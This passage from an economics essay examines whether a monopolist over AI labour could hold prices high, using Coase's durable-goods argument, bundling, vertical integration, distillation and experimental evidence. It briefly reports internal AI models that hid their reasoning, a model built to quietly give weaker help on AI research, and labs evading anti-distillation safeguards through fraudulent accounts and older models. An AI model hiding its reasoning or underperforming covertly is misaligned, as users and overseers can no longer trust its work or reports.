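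The assumption that values are independent is the most doubtful. A company that gains a lot from AI bookkeeping will probably also gain from AI programming, because it pays high wages, has its records in order or has managers who know how to use the technology. If each customer valued either every task at 100 or every task at 20, the bundle would be just one very large good. A seller that offered only the whole bundle would be back in the market with two kinds of buyer, where its profit falls towards 20.

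Whitmeyer's method also gives a minimum revenue when values are related, because independence matters only for showing that the bundle's total value is predictable. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of company, and values are independent within each kind. With enough tasks, the seller can be sure of earning roughly the average value for the less keen kind. In every row of this table, a quarter of all tasks are worth 100 and the overall average is 40:

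| How values are related | Guaranteed revenue per task, with very many tasks |
|---|---|
| All values are independent | 40 |
| Half of companies value 40% of tasks at 100, the others 10% | 28 |
| Half of companies value 50% of tasks at 100, the others none | 20 |
| Each company values all tasks at 100 or all at 20 | 20 |

Bundling removes the seller's uncertainty about which tasks a company values, but the seller still can't tell which companies value the whole bundle highly. In the third row, the bundle is worth 60 per task to half of companies and 20 to the rest. A committed seller could charge 60 and earn 30, while one without commitment would again be tempted to cut its price to 20 after the first sales.

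The seller can also reduce this uncertainty by looking at a company's size, industry and location, and perhaps estimating its wages. It can then charge a large law firm more than a small charity. Only the differences it can't see protect the customer. If traits the seller can observe explain most of the correlation in how much a company values different parts of the bundle, the remaining differences may be close to independent. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI labour, and it could determine whether a bundle earns the monopolist nearly all the value customers place on it or little more than Coase predicted.

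Computing costs are a further problem for bundles, because Whitmeyer assumes goods that cost nothing to supply. Suppose each task uses computing that costs 30. Customers with unlimited use would give the AI every task, including those worth only 20. The seller could then earn at most 40 − 30 = 10 per task.

The seller could do better by charging a fee for access and then selling tokens at marginal cost, the same price as under perfect competition. Customers would use the AI only for tasks worth 100, gaining 70 on a quarter of their tasks, or an average of 17.5 across all tasks. If a customer's total gain were predictable enough, the seller could set the fee just below it and keep nearly all the gain. Whitmeyer's proof does not cover this case, because the low-value tasks would no longer bring any gain, but the same averaging would make the total easy to predict.

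## The case that the best AI labour would not be sold

A monopolist over AI labour might not sell its best AI. It could run its strongest systems in its own businesses and sell everyone else a weaker model, or only finished products such as software and medicines. Buyers would then have no reason to wait for the best AI to get cheaper, because it would never be for sale.

### Too valuable to sell

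Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, an essay from July 2026, gives AI companies a rule of thumb. A company with a long lead should sell access to its best model at a high markup. If several companies are tied, competition pushes down the price of models, and the profit is in the products built on them. A company with a narrow lead may do best to "pull up the ladder" by keeping its newest model to itself and building products that competitors can't match with older models. The essay says OpenAI and Anthropic have narrow leads. A monopolist has a long lead, so by this rule it would sell access at a high markup.

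Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, gives a reason for AI companies to keep their best models in-house that could also apply to a monopolist. In financial trading, an advantage is worth less in total the more firms have it. An AI company that sells its best model to traders therefore reduces the advantage's total value and has to share what is left with them. Abramovitch puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year and names drug development as another business AI companies might enter.

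Davidson and Hadshar, who are worried about concentrated power, write in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that a single project would have "no incentive" to sell its most advanced systems to keep up with competitors, because it would have no competitors. In the comments, a reader objected that a project with a big lead could charge far more than its inference costs, and might need the money. One of the two replied that it could earn the money by selling weaker models at a large markup, while using the most advanced ones to entrench its lead. The reader mostly accepted this, but added that the motive to hoard "outweighs rather than annuls the direct economic incentive" to sell. A firm that keeps its best AI in-house gives up whatever customers would have paid for it, so using it in-house has to earn more than that.

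### A company that can keep growing

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AI would remove the main limit on a firm's size. Large companies can spread their fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than the number of people. Employees have their own aims, so they may hide information or work against one another, and the company has to monitor them. If all the workers were AIs that shared the chief executive's aims, nearly all of these costs would disappear. Wei Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run a whole economy.

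Part of the gain would come from pricing, because merged monopolies can supply each other at marginal cost. Suppose an AI monopolist sells by the token to the only maker of some product. Consumers value the product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each unit takes one unit of AI labour, which costs nothing to supply. The AI firm's most profitable price is 1/2. The maker adds its own margin and charges consumers 3/4, so only a quarter of them buy. The AI firm earns 0.125 and the maker 0.0625. If the two merged and kept the AI in-house, they would cut the consumer price to 1/2 and earn 0.25 together, and consumers' total gain would rise from about 0.03 to 0.125.

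Wei Dai's argument depends on AIs that reliably do what the chief executive wants. Companies were still some way from this in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two companies' strongest internal models were hard to control and sometimes hid their reasoning. The argument is also about conflicts inside a firm, and removing those conflicts would not give the firm the knowledge that other companies hold.

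### Only one monopoly profit

*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) describes an older argument that a monopolist gains nothing by entering its customers' markets. Chicago School economists, led on this point by Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued that each final product yields only one monopoly profit, and that the supplier of an essential input can collect all of it through the input's price.

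Suppose law firms use the AI to check contracts, and the most that each client would pay for a check is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the law firms compete hard enough, none of them can add a margin. The AI firm charges them 0.5 per check, and they charge clients the same. Half the clients buy, so the AI firm earns 0.25 per potential client. It could not earn more by opening its own law firm, because it would face the same demand. It might well earn less, since existing law firms may have lower costs or offer services that it can't.

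This argument assumes that the AI firm can collect the full value of its AI from every industry. It may not be able to if it has to charge everyone the same price. Suppose its AI can do, at no cost, a million drug-research tasks worth $100 each to drug companies and a million customer-service tasks worth $20 each. The most profitable single price is $100, which earns $100 million and leaves customer service to people. If the firm ran its own drug company and sold AI labour to everyone else at $20, it could earn $120 million.

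Other drug companies could also buy at $20 and compete with the firm, so it would sell a weaker model, good enough for customer service but not for drug research. The discussion under Davidson and Hadshar's post describes this strategy, and here profit alone would be reason enough to adopt it. But the strategy is profitable only if the firm is good at developing drugs. If it got less than $80 of value from each research task, it would earn more by selling its best model at $100. And if it could charge each industry a different price, it could earn the full $120 million without developing any drugs.

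### Secret deals bring back Coase's problem

Large customers often negotiate their prices in private, which can cost a monopolist much of its profit. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) is the original source of this result, and Rey and Tirole explain it with a supplier and two competing customers.

Suppose the AI firm has only two law firms as customers. Each orders enough AI labour to serve a quarter of the market and pays 0.125 for it. Clients pay 1/2 per check, so both law firms break even. The AI firm can now do better by secretly selling more to the first law firm. The joint income of the AI firm and the first law firm is highest if that law firm serves three-eighths of the market, which lowers the price of a check to 3/8. The first law firm then takes in about 0.141. The second takes in only about 0.094, less than the 0.125 it paid for the AI labour.

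The second law firm can foresee this, so it won't pay 0.125. In the equilibrium that Rey and Tirole find most plausible, each law firm serves a third of the market, a check costs 1/3, and the AI firm earns 0.222 instead of 0.25.

Rey and Tirole point out that this closely resembles Coase's argument. The AI firm hurts one customer by selling more to that customer's competitor, just as Coase's landowner hurts earlier buyers by selling more land later. Having more competing customers weakens the firm's power to keep its price high in the same way that having more chances to cut the price weakens the landowner's. Using the AI in-house solves the problem, as renting out the land does, because the firm then bears the loss from any extra supply itself.

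The next table extends the example to more law firms. It also shows what the AI firm would earn from one public price per token, with no other fees:

| Competing customers | Secret deals | One public price | In-house use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.248 | 0.25 |

Competition among customers wipes out the AI firm's profit if its deals are secret, but helps the firm if its price is public, because it stops customers from adding their own margins. A monopolist with many competing customers could therefore publish one price, stick to it, and earn almost as much as it would by running their businesses itself. Rey and Tirole conclude that laws requiring a supplier to treat all customers alike can strengthen its monopoly.

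A 2001 experiment by Martin and colleagues, which Rey and Tirole summarise, partly supports the theory. Output was close to the monopoly level when the supplier made public offers or owned one of its customers. When offers were secret, output was often higher and profit lower, though not always. Evidence from real industries is thin and mixed. One study Rey and Tirole cite found that cable companies that owned channels excluded rival channels. Another concluded that a long-term lease from the 1900s, which gave US Steel the exclusive right to mine large iron-ore properties, benefited the railways that bought its steel.

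### Rivals in the making and the value of being first

A customer may also use a strong model to help build a competing one. Abramovitch thinks open-source developers can catch up with the leaders in 6 to 12 months, partly through distillation, which means training their own models on a leading model's outputs. AI companies' contracts can forbid this, but withholding the model is more reliable. If withholding it delayed a rival by a year, the monopolist would earn another year of monopoly profit, which would at least partly offset the sales it gave up.

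Some work is valuable mainly to whoever does it first. A trader who spots a mispriced share profits only until others spot it. In medicine, a company with a small lead can get a patent that gives it the right to exclude everyone else.

These examples explain why the AI company would limit the number of users, but it doesn't have to be the only user itself. It could sell exclusive access to one trading firm, which would pay nearly the whole value of the advantage if it trusted the deal. Rey and Tirole also list exclusive deals as a solution. Trust would be difficult, though, because the AI runs on the AI company's computers and the trading firm couldn't easily check whether a competitor, or the AI company itself, was using it for the same trades.

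AI research may be the hardest use of AI labour to sell. A monopolist that uses its best model to develop the next one extends its lead, and any customer that bought that advantage would become a rival. The research also needs computers that could otherwise serve customers, so the more the firm expects to gain from it, the higher the minimum price it would accept for its AI labour.

### What AI companies did in 2026

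AI companies restricted some of their strongest models in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix security flaws. In June it added about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards against misuse. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

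Other restrictions came from the American government. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, after a directive barred foreign nationals from using them. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers, about 20 of them according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default and expected to widen access within weeks.

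The terms of these releases are better explained by safety than by hoarding. Glasswing's launch partners included Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals in AI. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current restricted model, for vetted security teams and life scientists, as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. The two have the same starting prices per token. On a test of scientific research tasks, the restricted version scored 75.3 per cent and the public one 74.6. A company trying to profit from scarcity would probably charge more for the restricted version and leave a larger performance gap between the two.

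Both companies also have much stronger models they have not released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the companies were struggling to make these models safe enough for the public. Some employees and researchers were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Outsiders might then benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Big Technology described the same arrangement but gave a different reason for it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Abramovitch believes companies already hold models back for longer than safety testing requires, but gives no figures.

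AI companies have also entered their customers' markets. Anthropic sells its own coding and design tools, so it competes with software companies that build on its models. In April 2026 it reportedly bought Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery start-up with fewer than ten people, for just over $400 million in shares (The Next Web, *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*). Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie were already using Claude (BioSpace, *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*). The purchase gave Anthropic expertise in its customers' field, but it doesn't show that the company planned to stop selling to them.

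In a few cases, a company has cut off a customer that was joining a rival. In 2025 Anthropic ended the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf, according to the company blog post *AI value chain*. OpenAI later cut off Cursor, another coding company, after SpaceX bought it. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Great Segmentation* that OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. Both decisions fit the worry about helping competitors, but a secure monopolist would worry less about that.

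### Reasons to sell anyway

Selling brings in money quickly. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), says that AI companies recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up. Ball adds that investors in data centres are counting on a nearly worldwide market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion to serve a hundred approved companies. Big Technology predicts that withholding the best models would wreck the revenue that AI companies earn from developers, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected withholding them, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands".

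A monopolist would be under less time pressure, because no competitor would be close to catching up. But it would still have to pay for its computers, and most in-house businesses would take longer to earn money than selling tokens does. A new drug, for example, needs years of trials. Trading pays sooner, but even the whole trading industry's $200 billion a year is small next to what a monopolist could charge for doing most of the world's skilled work.

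Customers also know things that an AI company doesn't. In August 2026 Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, argued that future progress in specialised fields will depend on companies' private data and their experts' unwritten knowledge, which companies are increasingly reluctant to hand over. This weakens Wei Dai's case for one giant firm. A monopolist could employ a million AI accountants that never disagreed and still not know why a particular client's figures look unusual. If customers can use the AI better than the monopolist could, the monopolist earns more by selling it to them and charging for the results.

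Catalini also warns that AI companies drive customers away by competing with them, and compares these companies to the Pennsylvania Railroad. In the 1870s an affiliate of the railroad expanded into oil refining. Standard Oil, which supplied most of the railroad's oil traffic, moved its freight to other lines, and bought the affiliate's assets after a price war and a strike. Rey and Tirole offer a similar explanation for why AT&T split off its equipment business in 1995. Regional phone companies bought much of that equipment, and might have switched suppliers for fear that AT&T would favour its own phone service. In both cases, though, the customers could switch to other suppliers, and Standard Oil would have had much less bargaining power if there had been only one railway.

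Competition would make withholding harder. The reader who debated with Davidson and Hadshar imagined several equally advanced projects, each of which would have to spend $10 million before it could sell access. A lone seller would earn $100 million, but if several sold, the price would fall to the cost of inference and each would lose its $10 million. All might therefore decide not to sell. The reader thought this unlikely, because the real cost of starting to sell may be low and the first seller would have an advantage in winning customers. One of the post's authors also doubted it, because any project could start selling at any time. A monopolist does not face this risk until an equally capable rival appears.

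Weaker rivals can still give the monopolist a reason to sell some AI labour. Rey and Tirole find that a firm which controls an essential input and competes with its customers will generally supply them with a limited amount if they could otherwise use an inferior substitute. Suppose a law firm could check a contract with an older open-weight model for $30, and the monopolist could do it for $1. Refusing to sell would not keep the law firm out of the market, so the monopolist would do better to sell it the check for just under $30 and reserve its strongest AI for work that no other model can do.

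## Is AI labour durable, and can its buyers wait?

Coase's argument works only if buyers leave the market for some time after a purchase and would lose little by delaying it. Those who expect renting to protect an AI monopolist think that buying inference doesn't take customers out of the market. *Photons = Tokens* supports them by describing tokens, unlike chips, as "consumed upon generation". That is true of the computing a customer pays for, but its output can last much longer.

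### Finished work

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer "owns its Outputs". A company that uses an AI to write a program or design a bridge can use the result for years without buying more tokens for it. The AI company therefore loses that customer for that project, as Coase's landowner loses each person who buys land.

Demand for AI labour as a whole falls by much less, because a company has many projects and much of its work recurs. A reply to one customer's email won't answer the next, and programs need repairs and additions. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so evidently many of them have more to do after finishing one piece of software. But that average may leave out people who finished a project and stopped.

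One finished product can also satisfy many buyers. If a company pays the AI to write a payroll program and sells copies to a thousand others, none of them has to commission its own. Once someone publishes a scientific discovery, nobody needs to pay for it again.

The seller could limit this by contract. Anthropic lets customers build products on Claude for their own users but bars them from using it "to build a competing product or service". If a monopolist's AI could do most skilled work, a payroll program built with it would arguably compete with the monopolist's AI payroll clerks, and the same clause might cover a large share of software. But customers would pay less for work they couldn't freely use.

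### Models trained on the AI's answers

A customer can also train its own "student" model on the AI's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation turns a temporary service into a lasting one for the customer, because the student can keep working for the cost of running it.

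Suppose a company pays a monopolist $30 million a year, and could spend $50 million to train a student model that does 60 per cent of the work equally well. The student would save $18 million a year in fees and cost $5 million a year to run. At 10 per cent interest, the student would have to stay good enough for just over five years to repay the $50 million. If the monopolist's new models made the student's work look poor before then, the company would do better to keep paying the monopolist the full $30 million a year.

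It is uncertain how much of the work a student model could take over. The newsletter Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged". Distillation can improve some abilities enormously, especially where the developer has no full training process of its own, but most distillation is more ordinary refinement of existing data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues less cautiously that a student model picks up general reasoning that helps with many other tasks.

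AI companies forbid much of this in their contracts. Anthropic's ban on competing products includes using Claude "to train competing AI models". A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Business terms* forbids using output "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services", with some exceptions. An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids customers to "develop models that compete with the Services". A bank that trained a model only for its own use might argue that it wasn't competing with anyone, even though the seller would lose the bank's business.

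### The distillation disputes of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has complained about unauthorised distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April White House warning that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

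Anthropic published larger figures in September, when it accused seven Chinese laboratories. It observed them over different periods, so the last column gives a rough daily average:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
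| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The same month, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' view that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI strategy. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

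The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. The accusers also have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic uses the distillation campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports.

If Anthropic's account is right, distillation had not ended MiniMax's and Moonshot's demand for Claude. Both companies had their own models but still wanted access to a better one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's work.

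### Hiding the reasoning

A seller can make its AI's answers less useful for training without making them useless to customers. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, which is valuable training material. Anthropic now supplies only a summary of this reasoning, tries to detect distillation, and can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts the full reasoning, and that several recent models accept the encrypted version back only from the account that created it or a linked one.

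EconoTimes reports Anthropic's early finding that these safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. The safeguards also burden honest customers, because some developers had to rewrite their software and Anthropic's filters can block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was pessimistic in July about stopping distillation.

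A seller can't hide the finished answer, because the customer is paying for it. Anthropic reports that resellers record customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought some. Recorded answers can evidently build up in a second-hand market, although *Photons = Tokens* argues that tokens can't.

The seller also has to protect its older models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. A monopolist would have no such competitor, but would still have a reason to retire old models or guard them as carefully as new ones.

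### Copies of the weights

A customer with a copy of the weights no longer needs the seller for work the model does well enough, but still has to pay for computers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the cost of running a mid-sized model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family at about $15,000 a month. A company spending $40,000 a month on comparable inference would save $25,000 by running its own copy. A company spending $5,000 would lose money on its own server, but it could buy from a provider that shares servers among many customers.

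Selling a copy of the weights removes only that buyer's demand, and a contract can forbid the buyer from passing the copy on. If someone leaks the weights, the seller loses customers willing to use a stolen model, and it can't undo the leak. Publishing the weights ends the monopoly over that model, because any provider can then offer it for little more than the cost of computing. Buyers can also build on published weights. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers basing products on Chinese open models.

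*Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that open-weight models affect the market mainly by giving customers a believable alternative, even if few of them switch. A monopolist would therefore have good reason to keep its weights on computers it controls.

### The ability to build a competing system

A customer that used AI labour to build an equally good AI would no longer need to buy from the monopolist, and could start selling to the monopolist's other customers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop the systems it uses to build its own models, and that Zhipu used Claude to write training tasks and score training data.

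AI companies can restrict this kind of help as well as forbid it. Anthropic designed Fable 5, released in June 2026, to give less effective help with developing leading language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised after an outcry and made the restriction visible, saying that an older model would answer the affected requests. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

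Losing a customer this way doesn't lead to the price cuts Coase described. His landowner cut the price to sell to people who hadn't yet bought, whereas the AI monopolist would have to match a rival's price. A high price makes such rivals more likely, because the more a customer pays each year, the more it would gain by building its own AI.

### What a year's delay costs

Much paid work is worth doing only on the day it comes up. A bank can't wait a year to check a suspicious payment, and a shop can't leave today's customers without answers until AI gets cheaper. If the AI costs too much, people do the work or nobody does, and the seller can't win that day's work back by cutting its price later. Other work can wait, such as translating an archive, replacing old software or designing a new product.

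Suppose a company could pay $100,000 to have the AI rewrite its ordering system now. The new system would add the same amount to profit at the end of every year from then on. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the project is worth paying for if it adds more than $10,000 a year. The company expects the price to fall to $70,000 in a year.

At 10% interest, paying $70,000 in a year costs about $63,600 in today's money, so waiting saves about $36,400 compared with paying $100,000 now. But the company also gives up a year's extra profit. If that profit is $25,000, the loss is about $22,700 in today's money, and the company should wait. If it is $60,000, the loss is about $54,500, and the company should buy now. The company breaks even if the profit is $40,000, which is the $30,000 price cut plus a year's interest on $100,000.

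| Expected price next year | Yearly profit below which the company should wait |
|---|---|
| $90,000 | $20,000 |
| $70,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | $70,000 |

The best projects go ahead immediately and the marginal ones wait, unless the expected price cut is very large.

Competition between buyers makes waiting more expensive. If a rival shop that upgrades first would permanently take $2,000 a year of the company's profit, that loss has a present value of $20,000 at 10 per cent interest. With a price of $70,000 next year, the break-even point falls from $40,000 to $20,000. The expected price cut may also never come. Anthropic can raise its list prices, and a new price takes effect within 30 days of its announcement.

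A seller has more power over price when the work loses value quickly. In the earlier market with values of 100 and 20 and δ at 0.9, high-value buyers would pay only 28 because they expected the price to fall to 20. If waiting one period also halves the good's value to every buyer, the later price is 10. A high-value buyer who waits then gains 50 − 10 = 40, which is worth 36 today, so that buyer will pay up to 64 now.

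### Cheaper computing and better models

A company may wait for a lower price even if it doesn't expect the monopolist to accept a smaller margin. Suppose the $100,000 price consists of $50,000 for computing and a $50,000 margin. If the cost of computing falls to $20,000 and the margin stays the same, next year's price is $70,000, and the company faces the same choice described above. AI prices have fallen quickly, and buyers would have this reason to wait even in a perfectly competitive market.

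A monopolist's margin can grow while its price falls. If customers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and marginal cost falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the static monopoly price falls from 0.75 to 0.6, but the margin rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Falling prices and patient customers are therefore weak evidence for Coase's argument. Better evidence would be a margin that shrinks as the keenest customers finish buying, while costs and competition stay the same.

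Better models have a similar effect. Suppose the ordering system would add $50,000 a year if bought now, and next year's AI would build a better one for the same $100,000. Waiting pays if the better system would add at least another $4,000 a year. This assumes the company couldn't cheaply improve the first system later, which it often could. And if models kept improving at that rate, waiting would pay again next year by the same calculation, so at some point the company has to buy a system that will soon be out of date.

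*Photons = Tokens* does not separate these reasons when it discusses chips. It treats buyers' willingness to wait for the next generation as part of Coase's problem, but buyers would also wait for a much better chip if the industry were competitive. The effect of durability is that chips already sold remain in use and compete with new ones.

### Where both conditions hold

Copies of the weights fit Coase's assumptions best, if buyers have computers to run them and don't need the AI urgently. Among uses of inference, a one-off project that can wait comes closest. A legal brief due tomorrow is a one-off purchase, but its buyer can't wait. A monthly report might wait a week, but the company will need another one next month.

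A seller that charges one price per token for all of this has only a limited reason to cut it. Suppose one-off projects make up a share a of the work that customers might give the AI this year, and the rest recurs every year. Values for both kinds run evenly from 0 to 1, and supply is free. If the firm charges 1/2 and nobody waits, the projects left over are all worth less than 1/2. Its best price next year, if it looks no further ahead, is

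1/2 − a/4.

If all the work is one-off, the price falls to 0.25, as it did for an ordinary durable good. If only a fifth of the work is one-off, the price falls only to 0.45, because a bigger cut would lose too much money on the recurring work. The cut would be even smaller if new projects arrived next year.

The firm could avoid this loss by offering a slower, cheaper service for work that isn't urgent. A shop couldn't use the slower service to answer today's customers, so the firm could keep charging shops 1/2 while it cut the price of projects to 1/4. But customers with projects would then expect the cuts and wait, which brings back Coase's problem for that part of the business. The problem would probably be worst just after the monopolist released a much better model, when many companies had old software and unfinished plans that the new model could handle.

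## Do durable-goods monopolists cut prices? Experiments and markets

Coase's argument depends on a seller who can't resist cutting the price and buyers who expect the cut. Economists have tested this mostly in laboratories, where they can give each buyer a value for an imaginary good, set how much waiting reduces earnings, and pay people according to how well they trade. There is much less evidence from real markets.

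### Early experiments

In 1995 Güth, Ockenfels and Ritzberger reported an experiment in which one seller faced ten buyers, whose values were spread evenly over a range, for two or three rounds of sales. When sellers and buyers are equally patient, the theory predicts an opening price somewhat below the static monopoly price. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), reviewing the early work in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, report that prices were typically above the static monopoly price. Some subjects had studied the theory beforehand, and EconPort's *Experiments on Durable Good Monopoly* reports that their prices were closer to the predicted level but still did not respond to the discount factor as the theory predicts.

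Rapoport, Erev and Zwick published a bargaining version the same year, with one seller, one buyer and a long series of possible offers. Prices fell from round to round, as the theory predicts. But sellers opened higher when waiting cost less, the opposite of Coase's prediction, and some opened above the static monopoly price. Buyers tended to accept too early, so sellers earned more than the theory predicts.

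Reynolds (2000), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly: Laboratory Market and Bargaining Experiments*, compared markets lasting one, two and six rounds, with either one buyer or five. Average prices were below the static monopoly price in every setting, but sellers set higher opening prices when they had several rounds than when they had only one, again the reverse of the prediction. Buyers often rejected prices at which they would have profited, and sellers then cut their prices, more so when they faced a single buyer. Reynolds doubted that any experiment would produce results consistent with the conjecture.

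### Experiments closer to the prediction

A year later, *Durable Goods, Coasian Dynamics, and Uncertainty* (Cason and Sharma, 2001) reported more favourable results. The seller faced two buyers, one who valued the good at 54 pesos and one who valued it at 18. A seller who could commit to one price would charge 54, because one sale at 54 earns more than two at 18. After each round, the market continued with a probability of 60, 75 or 90 per cent, which plays the role of δ. A high-value buyer who was sure that the next price would be 18 would pay at most 32.4, 27 or 21.6 pesos now, respectively.

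If everyone knows the two values for certain, the theory predicts the Pacman strategy, in which the seller holds out for nearly 54. Cason and Sharma showed that a little uncertainty about demand restores Coase's prediction, so they also ran a version in which each buyer had a 5 per cent chance of having the other value. In both versions, median opening prices were roughly at the level Coase predicted and well below 54, as if subjects were never quite certain about demand.

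Cason and Sharma also report lower opening prices when the discount factor was higher. Fanning and Kloosterman add that this happened only in the version with known values. In both versions, trading took more rounds than predicted because buyers held out longer.

In *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Privately Known Impatience*, Güth, Kröger and Normann (2002) studied an experimental market with one seller, one buyer and two rounds. Each side had a discount factor of 0.3 or 0.7 that the other could not see. The 72 participants each played 40 times. As predicted, patient buyers rejected profitable first offers more often than impatient buyers did, and patient sellers charged more than impatient sellers. Buyers paid more than the good was worth to them in only 6 of 1,037 purchases.

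### Why the results differ

Practice seems to matter. Güth and colleagues think participants had no real opportunity to learn in the 1995 experiment with ten buyers, which consisted of five or six games with changing rules. Even a simple market does not always produce the predicted result. In a later experiment by Cason and Reynolds, with two possible buyer values and at most two rounds, opening prices hardly varied with the probability of a second round.

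Short experiments are also a weak test of Coase's argument. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, supply is free, and there are two rounds. If both sides have the same discount factor, a formula in Güth and colleagues' paper gives an opening price of

(2 − δ)²/(2(4 − 3δ)).

The predicted opening price is 0.5 when δ is 0, falls to 0.444 when δ is 2/3, and then rises towards 0.5 again as δ approaches 1, so greater patience should raise the opening price once δ exceeds 2/3. The largest predicted fall is 11 per cent, which a few confused subjects could easily hide. The large losses Coase described require many rounds, so the strongest evidence against the theory comes from Reynolds's six-round markets and Rapoport's long negotiations.

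Those sellers may have expected buyers not to think ahead. A very patient seller whose buyers ignore future prices would charge 2/3 in the first round and 1/3 in the second, earning 1/3, more than the static monopoly profit of 1/4. Such a seller would use an extra round to try a high price first, which would explain why more rounds raised opening prices. That expectation would also explain why practice helps, since sellers can learn that buyers do wait.

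Fanning and Kloosterman suggest another cause. People in bargaining experiments routinely reject offers that would give the other side much more than they would get. A seller who dislikes giving a high-value buyer a bargain may hold out for a high price, and a seller who cares only about money can profit by doing the same. The early predictions assumed that everyone cared only about money.

### Bargaining over chips

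Fanning and Kloosterman designed an experiment in which the hidden information was a concern for fairness. A proposer offers a responder some of 100 chips. If the responder refuses, the chips lose 5 per cent of their value and the proposer makes another offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. In the most informative version, a chip is worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money gives the responder 75 chips.

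If a responder refuses a low offer, the proposer has reason to suspect that the responder insists on equality, and to raise the offer. Responders who care only about money can foresee this and refuse low offers too. The proposer therefore does best to offer close to 75 chips from the start, just as Coase's monopolist sets its first price near the lowest value any buyer might place on the good.

For comparison, other subjects played a version with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In all, 236 students took part. The table shows averages for the last five matches when chips were worth more to the proposer:

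| | Single offer | Repeated offers |
|---|---|---|
| First offer to the responder (chips) | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| Smallest first offer the responder would accept (chips) | 36.1 | 71.6 |
| Proposer's payoff | 99.8 | 72.0 |
| Responder's payoff | 46.6 | 70.7 |

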